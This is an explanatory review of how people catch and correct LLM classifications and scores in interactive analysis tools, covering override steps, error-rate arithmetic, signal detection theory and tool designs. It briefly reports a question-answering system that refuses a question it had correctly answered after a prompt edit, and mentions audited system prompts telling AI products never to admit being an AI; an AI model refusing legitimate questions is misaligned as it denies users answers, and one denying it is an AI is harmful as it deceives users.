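# How People Catch and Correct an LLM's Classifications and Scores in Interactive Analysis Tools

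## What it means to overrule a model's judgement

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots like ChatGPT, now sort and score text that people once had to read item by item, such as customer comments, student essays, CVs and patient notes. The models make mistakes, so some tools built around them let users review the results and change any that seem wrong.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinician preparing for a mass casualty incident who wants an LLM to rate injuries from 1 to 4, with 4 the most severe. The patient records are simulated, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scores them. One patient is a six-year-old girl trapped under a bus seat who has no pulse and is not breathing. Both GPT-4.1 and the clinicians who supplied the reference scores give her a 4. Another is a boy who is breathing fast, bleeding from the ears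 and bruised on the neck, but has a pulse and makes eye contact. GPT-4.1 also gives him a 4, while the clinicians give him a 2.

The clinician cannot tell why the boy got a 4. The model may have ignored his breathing rate or given too much weight to the bleeding. Even if the clinician identifies the cause correctly, rewriting the model's instructions might not change the score.

The boy's score of 4 is an LLM judgement, which is a label or score that a large language model assigns to an item. An interactive analysis tool is software that lets a user explore a collection of items and see and change the model's judgements. An override is the user's decision to replace the model's judgement with another, in this case by changing the 4 to a 2.

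### The steps of an override

For an override to work, the user has to look at the item, notice that the judgement is wrong (detection), decide on a better answer and enter it. The tool then has to carry the change into the results and, ideally, to similar items. Chopra and colleagues built Attune, a tool that turns corrections into constraints on the next round of scoring. In their walkthrough, a clinician finds a patient with respiratory distress among the least severe cases, drags the patient's score from 1 to 3 and starts a re-score. Two more patients with respiratory distress move up, and the tool's written rule for a score of 3 now mentions the symptom.

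Each step can fail. Looking fails because there is too much to read. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check the points an AI had awarded on two exercises with 41 student answers each, which left under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

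Even someone who reads the item may miss the error, because a child bleeding from the ears sounds like an emergency and a score of 4 next to the record strengthens that impression.

Users need a standard to decide on a better answer, and they often don't have one when they start. Chopra and colleagues watched 12 people experienced in LLM scoring try an early prototype, and most of them worked out their criteria only as they went through the model's output. In a later study, a participant who was scoring essays said that without a rubric it is easy to be harsh on the first few. A user might therefore override the model's score for an essay early in a session but accept the same score an hour later.

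Users who had to describe a correction in a chat box found this difficult. "I don't know how to phrase this," said one of the 12. Another wanted a fixed rule that no essay under 5,000 characters could score above 5, which the prototype couldn't enforce. Workplace rules can also discourage people from overriding a model. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, suggest that people who must file a report after each override may hold back when they can't think of a good explanation.

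A correction also has to reach the records the user meant it to change. The prototype rewrote its prompt after each piece of feedback and scored every record again, so a correction could affect almost any number of them. One user wanted a local change and complained that "the LLM re-scored everything". Another expected a broad change and found that it affected very few candidates. Anything the tool has already computed from the old judgement needs updating too. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Atoms for Scalable Text Analysis in Data Analytics*, describe a system that stores the model's labels as an ordinary table column. They point out that a single wrong value in that column can feed several later calculations. The user can fix the column and rerun what depends on it, but Xie and colleagues did not measure how much effort that takes.

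### Undercorrection and overcorrection

The model's judgement is either right or wrong, and the user either accepts it or changes it. That makes four outcomes.

| | User accepts it | User changes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's judgement is wrong** | Undercorrection: the error stays | Correction, if the new answer is right |
| **Model's judgement is right** | The right answer stays | Overcorrection: the user adds an error |

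The undercorrection rate is the share of the model's wrong judgements that the user accepts, and the overcorrection rate is the share of its right judgements that the user changes. Because the two rates are shares of different totals, even a small overcorrection rate can introduce many errors when most of the model's judgements are right.

Suppose a model labels 1,000 comments and gets 100 wrong. The base rate of errors (the share of judgements that are wrong before anyone checks) is 10%. A reviewer fixes 60 of the 100 wrong labels, which is an undercorrection rate of 40%, but also changes 45 of the 900 right ones, which is an overcorrection rate of 5%. The total falls only from 100 errors to 85, because the 45 new errors offset three-quarters of the fixes. If a better model got 50 labels wrong, review at the same two rates would increase the number of errors from 50 to about 68. If *e* is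 the base rate, *u* the undercorrection rate and *o* the overcorrection rate, the share of wrong judgements after review is *eu* + (1 − *e*)*o*, assuming that every change to a wrong judgement makes it right.

That assumption fails when, for example, the clinician moves the boy from 4 to 3, because the score is then closer to the reference but still wrong. The table also assumes there is an answer key. The clinicians' scores serve as one for triage, but reasonable people disagree about many themes and marks, and in those cases it is unclear which row of the table a judgement belongs in.

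### Anchoring and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite evidence against it. Sterz and colleagues quote an older description of people using the output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The user sees the 4 and never opens the boy's record. A good system makes this more likely, because people who have found a tool reliable have sensible reasons to turn their attention elsewhere. If nothing bad happens for long enough, they can develop what psychologists call learned carelessness.

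Anchoring happens when a first suggested answer pulls a person's own judgement towards it, and it can affect even someone who reads everything. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high reoffending score alongside the facts of the case and pays more attention to the facts that agree with it. A clinician who sees the 4, reads the boy's whole record, dwells on the bleeding and settles on 3 has probably anchored. A colleague's pencilled note could have had the same effect without any automation.

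An accepted label does not show which of these influenced the person, and each calls for a different remedy. Getting people to open the record helps reduce automation bias, but it does little to reduce anchoring while the 4 is on the screen. To reduce anchoring, the tool would have to ask for a blind label, which the person gives before seeing the model's answer.

People also make the opposite mistake and override accurate outputs. Sterz and colleagues note that users do this when they trust the system too little or are too confident in themselves. In a badly designed job, some may even change outputs to feel needed.

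### What there is to notice

The simplest error is a wrong label, such as a complaint marked as praise. Wrong labels can be unevenly spread across classes. Xie and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, assign one of four sentiment labels to each of 32,179 app reviews. It got 82% right on average over three runs, but most of its errors were in the less common classes. A user who spot-checks at random will mostly see the common classes, where the labels are accurate.

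An error in a score also has a size. The boy's 4, for example, is off by two points. The error may also be part of a general drift, in which the items are in the right order but are all scored too high. Changing one score then leaves the others uncorrected.

Some errors come from matching keywords instead of reading the text. Xie and colleagues compared their system with several alternatives on 40 spreadsheet analysis requests. Some of the alternatives judged sentiment using lists of positive and negative words, and these mislabelled sarcastic feedback. On the screen, such a label looks like any other. Correcting it for one sarcastic comment doesn't change the word list, which can mislabel the next one.

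Categories can be incoherent too, as happened when software grouped comments into issues by shared vocabulary. In a separate test, Claude Code had to invent its own categories, and between three and eight of them per run matched nothing in the reference list. Some combined several topics ("bugs, crashes & performance") and others were catch-alls ("general criticism & complaints"). A crash report does belong under "bugs, crashes & performance", so a user checking row by row would find nothing to override. The user has to correct the list of categories instead.

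Models also sometimes leave rows out of their output. When Xie and colleagues used a single prompt with no surrounding software, the model dropped between 461 and 643 rows per run on tasks that needed an answer for every row. In a smaller test, they asked GPT-4.1 to sort a table in one call. It returned 79 rows of a 100-row table and 400 rows of a 1,000-row table. They ran each size only once, on an older model with a bare prompt, so these figures don't show how often current tools lose rows.

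They do show why a user can miss the loss. All 400 returned rows might be right, so a user who checks every one would find nothing to change, even though some 600 items are missing. A missing item has no label to accept or reject, so it isn't counted in the two-by-two table or in either error rate. Filters hide mistakes in a similar way. If a user asks for comments from customers who may be about to leave, and the model wrongly discards one, the user won't see it.

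Catching an omission requires comparing the output with the input. Software can catch lost rows, sometimes just by counting them. Xie and colleagues' system checks that each input row has exactly one output before it recombines the batches. Wrongly filtered comments are harder to catch, since the user has to read some of the discarded ones.

### Four conditions, applied to a button

Sterz and colleagues argue that putting a person in charge of checking reduces risk only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

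Causal power means that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. In an analysis tool, correcting a label has to change the label that the final analysis uses. Sterz and colleagues call a control that only seems to work a pseudo-option, and give a broken stop button as one example. A "change label" button would also be a pseudo-option if it updated the screen but left the old label in the exported file, or if the next re-score undid the change.

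Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it. The user needs to see the comment next to its label and to know whether the button will change only that row or every row like it. Participants in the Attune study wanted the tool to prompt them about this when they moved an item. Seeing the model's reasons may also help, but Chopra and colleagues warn that the reasons their tool displays are rationalisations after the fact and may not be what caused the score, so a user could correct the stated reason without correcting the actual cause.

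Self-control means that the person can choose any of the available actions and follow through. Exhaustion and boredom both undermine it. Sterz and colleagues describe someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. A reviewer's mind could also wander after three hundred correct labels in a row.

Having fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. A user with a working override button, the full text and a clear head may still click through the items without checking them, just to finish early. Worse, a racist admissions officer could use the same button to lower the rank of highly ranked applicants of colour.

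On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. A reviewer whose correction button does not work is therefore not responsible for the labels they tried and failed to change, even if they signed them off. The argument is conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues leave experiments to determine which features of a tool or a job help.

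Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text of the EU AI Act, people overseeing an AI system classed as high-risk must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to "disregard, override or reverse the output". The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, last updated in October 2026.

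## What theory predicts about people checking a model

A reviewer who leaves an error in place may not have noticed it, or may have doubted the label and let it stand. The undercorrection rate does not distinguish between these cases. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, provides separate measures of how well a person can tell wrong judgements from right ones and how readily they act on a doubt.

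### Skill and suspicion

The hit rate, *H*, is the share of errors the reviewer catches, which equals one minus the undercorrection rate. The false-alarm rate, *F*, equals the overcorrection rate.

The theory treats each item as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence that the label is wrong. A sarcastic comment marked as praise usually gives more than a plain complaint marked as a complaint. In the simplest version the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right labels and one for wrong labels, and the reviewer changes a label whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it. A reviewer with a *d′* of zero cannot tell right labels from wrong ones at all. The criterion, *c*,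 is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the formulas for a person checking AI-assisted work:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A positive *c* means the reviewer is reluctant to change labels, and a negative *c* means they are quick to change them.

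A reviewer who catches 70% of errors and changes 5% of right answers has a *d′* of about 2.2 and a *c* of about 0.6. If they became more sceptical but no more skilled, and *c* fell to 0, they would catch 86% of errors but change 14% of right answers. A more skilled reviewer, with a *d′* of about 2.7, might also catch 86% of errors while still changing only 5% of right answers. Counting only the errors caught would give both reviewers the same score. That is why Peh and colleagues, who design tests of how well people work with AI, put true but surprising statements next to the planted errors and score both.

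Overall accuracy can also mislead, because a reviewer who leaves ten errors in place can end up with the same total as one who adds ten. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticizes studies that report only accuracy and agreement with the AI for this reason. It also found that the design of the tool shifted people's thresholds even when they were experts in the subject.

A checking test usually contains few errors. A reviewer who catches five out of five has a hit rate of 1, for which *z* is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, which gives 5.5 out of 6, or 0.92. Even with this correction, Peh and colleagues advise estimating *d′* across several tasks.

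### When review adds more errors than it removes

If *e* is the model's error rate, review removes a share *eH* of all items from the error count and adds a share (1 − *e*)*F*. Assuming that the reviewer replaces every error they catch with the right answer, review helps only if

*eH* > (1 − *e*)*F*

In other words, *H*/*F* has to exceed the ratio of right judgements to wrong ones. When 5% of judgements are wrong, that ratio is 19. For the reviewer with *H* = 0.70 and *F* = 0.05, *H*/*F* is only 14.

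So in 1,000 items with 50 errors, this reviewer fixes 35 and creates about 47 new ones (5% of 950), which raises the total to about 62. They break even when the model is wrong on 6.7% of items, which is *F*/(*H* + *F*), and add more errors than they fix when the model's error rate is lower.

Now suppose the tool shows the same reviewer only 100 items it has flagged as doubtful, and 40 of those are wrong. The reviewer corrects 28 of them and introduces 3 new errors. Ten errors remain among the 900 items nobody reviewed and 12 among the flagged ones, so with the 3 new ones the total is 25, half of the original 50. The reviewer is no more accurate than before, but sees far fewer right answers that they could change to wrong ones.

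This assumes that *H* and *F* stay the same on flagged items, which is optimistic, since items that are hard for a model may also be hard for people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy well above their unaided level on the items the model got right, but didn't meaningfully raise it on the items the model got wrong. Participants who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. If *H* fell to 0.40 on the flagged items and *F* rose to 0.15, the reviewer would fix 16 errors and create 9, and total errors would fall only from 50 to 43.

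When there are more than two possible answers, a reviewer may catch an error but replace it with another wrong answer, such as changing the boy's 4 to a 3. If *r* is the share of caught errors that the reviewer replaces correctly, the condition becomes *eHr* > (1 − *e*)*F*. At *r* = 0.6, reviewing the flagged items fixes about 17 errors instead of 28, and 36 remain overall instead of 25. Reviewing all 1,000 items with the same *r* would leave about 76 errors. The break-even error rate would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%.

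*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI error detection and human correction for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. In the main scenario, the AI flags 80% of detectable errors and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among the flags. When reviewers correct only 60%, 17 jurisdictions reach the target with AI-only review and 24 do when it is combined with ordinary review. When the AI instead flags only 60% of detectable errors, the figures are 17 and 25. These rates are assumptions, not measurements, but in the simulation, lowering either one to 60% has about the same effect on how many jurisdictions reach the target.

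### How strong a doubt should be

The reviewer who made things worse on the full set of 1,000 items had reasonable skill. Their trouble was a threshold that was too low for a model that was usually right. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the threshold that maximises expected value:

*β*\* = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [(*V*<sub>CR</sub> + *C*<sub>FA</sub>) / (*V*<sub>H</sub> + *C*<sub>M</sub>)]

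The first bracket is the odds that the judgement is right before anyone checks it. In the second, *V*<sub>CR</sub> is the value of leaving a right judgement alone, *C*<sub>FA</sub> the cost of changing one, *V*<sub>H</sub> the value of catching an error and *C*<sub>M</sub> the cost of missing one. *β*\* is a likelihood ratio. A change is worth making only if the evidence is at least *β*\* times as probable when the judgement is wrong as when it is right.

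With equal stakes and a 5% error rate, *β*\* is 19. The reviewer in the example changes labels at a ratio of about 3.4. If they required a ratio of 19 instead, they would catch 39% of the model's errors and change fewer than 1% of its right answers. Total errors in 1,000 items would fall from 50 before review to about 37. The table compares the two policies for 1,000 items at the same skill, a *d′* of 2.17.

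| Model's error rate | Errors before review | After review, threshold unchanged | After review, best threshold | Errors caught at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 75 | 63 | 53% |
| 5% | 50 | 62 | 37 | 39% |
| 1% | 10 | 52 | 9 | 15% |

At a 1% error rate, the ideal reviewer with this level of skill misses 85% of errors, and review hardly changes the total. A reviewer can therefore miss rare errors without being careless. For a person to catch most of the last 1%, wrong labels have to be easier to tell from right ones, because asking for more suspicion only moves the reviewer towards the middle column.

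The advice can reverse when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Suppose clinicians review only cases that a model has rated as minor, and leaving a wrong rating in place is ten times as harmful as changing a right one. At a 5% error rate *β*\* drops to 1.9, so the reviewer who acted at 3.4 was slightly too reluctant. The number of errors still rises from 50 to about 62, but the total harm falls from 500 to about 197, counting each missed error as 10 and each spoiled answer as 1. For most theme labels it is hard to see why a wrong label from the model would be worse than one the reviewer introduced, so the simple count of errors is the better guide.

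The same formula applies when a tool flags some items and not others. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best response to a system that raises alerts is to use two thresholds, a lower one after an alert and a higher one when there is none. Among the 100 flagged items, where 40% are wrong, *β*\* is only 1.5.

All of this requires the reviewer to know roughly how often the model is wrong, and people often don't. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that research on diagnostic automation generally finds that people depend more on a system as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. People may also miss a decline in reliability. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a diagnostic AI became less reliable during the experiment. Afterwards,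 only 12.5% of the 48 participants reported noticing the decline, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

### Adding the reviewer's time

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models the time spent checking, which signal detection theory leaves out. A worker decides how many minutes to spend checking an AI's draft, and the chance of finding an error grows with time but with diminishing returns. In the main example, if a draft contains an error, finding it takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it takes up 600 minutes later. Checking then saves time on average only if more than 0.85% of drafts are wrong (5/(600 − 10)).

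Above that rate, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. By Lijo's formula, it is about 12 minutes per draft when 10% of drafts are wrong and under a minute when 1% are. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. As the model improves, a worker who responds sensibly therefore saves time on checking but lets the same share of errors through. Quality improves only once the model is good enough to skip checking.

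A worker who believes the model's error rate is a tenth of its true value will work faster but let more errors through. In Lijo's example, this worker saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors, provided the true error rate is above about 8.5%. A worker who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes, so Lijo recommends being too suspicious rather than too trusting. However, Lijo's analysis assumes that the worker repairs only real errors and always repairs them properly. A suspicious worker who also changes correct labels would lose some or all of that advantage.

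Lijo tested the over-trust prediction on an AI reviewer checking briefs against company filings. When the reviewer was told that the drafting model made errors a tenth as often as it really did, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The test did not measure whether people would respond as strongly to a stated error rate.

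### Rare errors are easy to miss

The evidence that people miss rare things comes mostly from visual search, in which someone looks for a target among distractors. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original finding by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that when the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that also found it in trained radiologists, airport security staff and drivers looking for road hazards.

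*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, with a standardised difference of 1.80 in the criterion. Sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, since small studies reported the largest effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The shift is still in the direction given by the formula for *β*\*, so some of the extra misses come from people adapting sensibly to the odds.

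Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Sixty people searched for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of displays. After one in four displays, they reported whether their mind had been on the task. Mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect in most analyses.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart from hit and false-alarm rates alone. Suppose the reviewer with *H* = 0.70 and *F* = 0.05 stops paying attention for 40% of the items and accepts those labels unread. *H* falls to 0.42 and *F* to 0.03, giving a *d′* of 1.7 and a *c* of 1.0. The reviewer now appears somewhat less skilled and much more trusting, though their skill and threshold on the items they read have not changed. Telling such a reviewer that misses are serious would probably help less than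 giving them a break.

Adding reviewers may not help, because a majority vote removes random slips but amplifies a bias that most of the voters share. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed how students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, and a majority vote of seven judgements missed slightly more. If each of three independent reviewers is right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half.

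### What carries over to AI output

An analyst checking labels differs from a baggage screener in ways that could matter, including the feedback they get. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted more when people learned after every display whether they had been right. Reviewers of LLM labels rarely learn this, because no reviewer would be needed if someone already knew the right answer. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking fake IDs, gives the same reason for the lack of feedback in ID screening.

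Without feedback, the shift can reverse. The same study describes experiments in which people sorted dots as blue or purple and started calling purple dots blue as blue ones became rare. *How one block of trials influences the next* found the usual low-prevalence effect in judgements of skin lesions when participants got feedback. Without feedback, the effect disappeared and reversed slightly, though the reversal was not statistically significant. Feedback seems to matter partly because people learn the odds from it. The students in the blood-cell experiment missed half of the cancerous cells even though they got no feedback during the main task, but the researchers had told them what share of the cells were cancerous.

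This leads to two opposite predictions about label checking. A reviewer who knows that the model is 99% accurate may stop looking for errors. A reviewer who doesn't know this, and who has found nothing wrong for an hour, may start to treat slightly odd labels as mistakes. The second habit would leave more labels wrong, because out of every 1,000 labels, 990 are correct and could be wrongly changed, while only 10 need fixing.

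Experiments with automated advice partly support these predictions. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people used advice of high or low reliability. Reliability had no significant overall effect on how often they correctly rejected bad advice. But people who saw the most transparent version rejected bad advice less often when the system was more reliable. This result fits the low-prevalence effect, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one planned comparison.

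Other results challenge the theory's assumption that skill stays constant. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports experiments in which people decided whether two faces matched while seeing an AI's prediction. When the prediction was wrong, their performance dropped steeply and their sensitivity was lower. A wrong answer on the screen may therefore make the evidence harder to judge, as anchoring would predict, as well as discourage a correction. If so, the table above overstates what a well-chosen threshold can achieve. Measured detection rates for AI errors, which a later section covers, are a better guide to *H* than anything from visual search. None of the experiments described here tested the situation the prediction is about, in which people check an LLM's labels while its error rate falls from, say, 10% to 1%.

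### Monitoring as a search for cues

*H* and *F* describe the outcome of a review but not the evidence the reviewer had. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a framework for that evidence. It describes monitoring as gathering cues, such as a broken rule, a low confidence estimate or a mismatch with an outside benchmark, until there is enough evidence to step in. The framework draws on discussions at a 2025 research seminar and on an earlier signal detection account in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024).

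The cue has to be available, and the person has to notice it and interpret it correctly. For example, a model might label the comment "great, another update" as "praise". If the tool shows only the label, the cue is not available. If the comment is the fortieth line on a crowded screen, the reviewer may not notice it. If they don't know that the previous update deleted users' files, they may read the comment as sincere. All three failures lower *d′*, but better layout would help only with the second. A reviewer who interprets the cue correctly still needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention that is feasible in the time they have. Gaube and colleagues based these last requirements on conditions from Sterz and colleagues.

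They also distinguish checking single outputs as they appear from watching how a system behaves over many cases, where some cues exist that no single output contains. When a model scores every essay slightly too high, no single score may look wrong, but someone comparing this month's average with last month's might see the drift immediately.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template showed that two people shared the oversight role in a way that could let each leave the job to the other. Finding such problems is useful for design, but it is not evidence that people catch more errors in workplaces that use the template. The framework recognizes that review can make things worse, and its most demanding standard, synergy, requires people to correct wrong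 outputs and leave right ones alone.

### When nobody agrees on the answer

Every formula so far sorts judgements into right and wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) questions whether people overseeing AI always have a true outcome to compare against. Its example is a system that selects candidates for job interviews, whose provider specifies minimum selection rates for minority groups as its test of fairness. It is unclear whether the employer's reviewer has to accept that definition. If the reviewer defines fairness differently and overrides the system, the override is a false alarm by the provider's standard but a hit by the reviewer's. The paper concludes that this makes it much harder to establish whether automation bias influenced a decision.

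The problem applies equally to themes and essay scores. Suppose two experienced markers disagree on 100 of 1,000 essays, and a model matches the first marker every time. A reviewer who shares the second marker's taste changes only those 100 scores, to the ones the second marker gave. The reviewer has fixed no errors and introduced 100 if the first marker's scores are treated as correct, but has fixed all 100 errors and introduced none if the second marker's are.

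Agreeing on a written rubric beforehand makes hits and false alarms meaningful again, but they then measure how well the reviewer applies the rubric, not whether the rubric is good. This also works only while the criteria stay the same, and most people who tried the Attune prototype were still working out their criteria.

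## How tools let users change labels, scores and rules

A reviewer who finds a wrong label can correct the label or try to correct whatever produced it. Correcting the label changes one item, with a predictable result. The second approach, called steering, changes many judgements at once through edits to examples, instructions, criteria or rules, and is often the only practical option when a model has made the same mistake several hundred times. But steering can also spread the reviewer's own mistakes, because a new instruction may make correct labels wrong on items the reviewer never opens.

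### One item at a time

In the simplest interfaces, the model proposes labels and a reviewer confirms or corrects them one by one, a method researchers call pre-annotation. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, built one such interface to audit system prompts, the usually hidden instructions that developers write to control how an AI product behaves. They had Claude Opus 4.6 search the system prompts of 88 commercial products for sentences that protect users and sentences that work against them, such as an instruction never to admit to being an AI.

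Each proposal appears on a card showing the sentence, its topic (such as privacy), a score of +1 for protective or −1 for problematic, and the model's reason. The reviewer can accept, reject or modify the proposal and attach a note. The full system prompt stays visible next to the cards, so the reviewer can select and add a sentence the model missed.

Lin and colleagues told the model to include anything that might be relevant, because they considered a missed sentence worse than a false alarm. This turns some errors that reviewers can't see into ones they can, but it also gives them more cards to reject, and a reviewer who accepts too readily will let more bad proposals through. Three experts then checked the cards that the first reviewers had kept. They kept a problematic label only if all three agreed, because a false accusation could damage a product's reputation. The audit ended with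 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones.

Rejecting a card affects no other card. If the model had misread the same stock phrase in 30 products, the reviewers would have had to reject 30 cards. But a mistaken rejection affects only one label, and a corrected label stays corrected because the model does not run again.

### Examples and instructions in the prompt

A correction affects more of the model's output when the tool adds it to the prompt as an example. *LLMCode* (Oksanen, Lucero and Hämäläinen, 2025) describes a tool of the same name for qualitative coding, in which researchers highlight passages of text and attach short labels called codes. The user first codes some texts by hand, without seeing any model output, then chooses some of them as examples for the prompt and keeps the rest as a test. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, codes the test texts, and the interface shows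 its highlights next to the user's in a different colour.

Two measures help the user find disagreements. Intersection over union measures overlap as the number of characters that both the person and the model highlighted, divided by the number that either highlighted. Modified Hausdorff distance estimates how far apart their codes are in meaning, from 0 for identical codes up to 2. In one example, the person and the model highlight the same sentence about Barbie and the colour pink, but the person codes it as "cultural trends" and the model as "improvements", so the overlap is 1 and the distance is 0.15. In another, both use the code "travel frequency" but highlight different parts of the sentence, so the overlap and distance are both 0.

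Sorting by either measure brings the worst disagreements to the top. The user can then change the examples, edit the instructions or reconsider their own codes, and run the model again. Sorting finds errors more efficiently than random spot-checking, but only in texts the user has already coded.

Oksanen and colleagues tested how much examples help, using texts that 11 design students had coded. On average, both measures improved with more examples, but results varied widely between students. Part of the improvement on the measure of meaning probably came from repetition, because later texts often needed codes that were already in the examples. The model generally did worse on texts whose codes were less like those in the examples. Corrected examples therefore seem better for showing where an existing code applies than for conveying a theme the user has not yet named.

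DeTAILS (Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace, 2025), a tool for finding themes in Reddit discussions, gives researchers both precise and imprecise controls. An LLM drafts a codebook (a list of codes with definitions) from a sample of posts, the researcher edits it as plain text, and the LLM applies it to the remaining posts. The LLM then groups the codes into clusters and themes, shown on screen as buckets. Dragging a code into another bucket moves only that code. The researcher can also click "Redo with feedback" and describe a change in words, but the LLM then regroups the codes and could move any of them.

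Researchers can also go back and change an earlier phase, and DeTAILS updates the later phases to match. If they redefine a code, for instance, DeTAILS updates which posts it applies to and the themes that contain it. Any tool that does this has to protect corrections the user made by hand in the later phases, since regenerating the themes could undo them. A record of past changes helps with that. *Efficiency with Rigor! A Trustworthy LLM-powered Workflow for Qualitative Data Analysis* (Gao, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tool, MindCoder, that lets users revise the intermediate codes and logs each of their steps.

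### Why a rewritten prompt is a weak control

When users of the early Attune prototype typed a complaint into the chat box, an LLM wrote a new, self-contained task description that took the complaint into account, rather than just adding it to the existing prompt (as described by Chopra and colleagues). A user who wrote only about fractures could therefore have every record rescored using a prompt that had also changed in other ways.

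Rewording a prompt can change the results even when its meaning stays the same. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports a test of several rewordings of one annotation prompt. Replacing words with synonyms changed the results by about 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Turning verbs into nouns changed them by 16.5 points, and the version with rearranged clauses differed from the others by 8 to 28 points. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) suggests a partial reason. In its analysis, the template (the fixed text around each question) influenced the model's raw output scores more than the questions did. Every item shares the template, so editing it can affect all of them.

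*Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (2026) traces the damage from one such edit, a rewrite of the answer prompt in a system that answers questions instead of scoring. The edit broke 15 correct answers, and in 13 of those cases the supporting evidence was still available to the system. In one of the 13, the question was which company had probably signed an endorsement deal with a man called John. The system correctly answered "Under Armour" before the edit and refused to answer after it.

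Scores can also change when nobody has edited anything. One user of the Attune prototype asked, "Same prompt, same everything, but now I have a different distribution, why?!" LLMs choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts flipped 13.9% of the time on repeated trials at a temperature of 1, and 7.9% of the time at 0. The paper attributes the flips at 0 to the way the provider's servers process requests, such as small differences in rounding.

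How consistently an LLM marks the same work depends on the task. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that, at a temperature of 0, between 89% and 94% of marks on structured curriculum questions were identical across repeated runs, compared with only about 10% of marks on essays.

Newer models can score much more consistently. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on one criterion at a time. Even at a temperature of 1, each model's repeated scores agreed with a kappa of 0.89 to 0.97, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement with human raters was only 0.56 to 0.75, so many of the stable scores still differed from the human ones. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) similarly found that, for essays, temperature caused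 much of the variation between repeated scores but hardly changed how harsh each model was on average. Averaging the scores from five runs therefore reduces the random variation but leaves the model's bias in place.

Better prompts reduce prompt sensitivity. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) attributes much of it to prompts that leave the task unclear, and finds that adding examples is the most consistent remedy. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 64 versions of an annotation prompt. Explicit classification rules increased agreement with human labels the most, though only by about 0.03. The labels that changed from prompt to prompt were often on texts that people also found hard to code, although this pattern was stronger for some models than for others. Users who edit a prompt may therefore want to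 check borderline items first.

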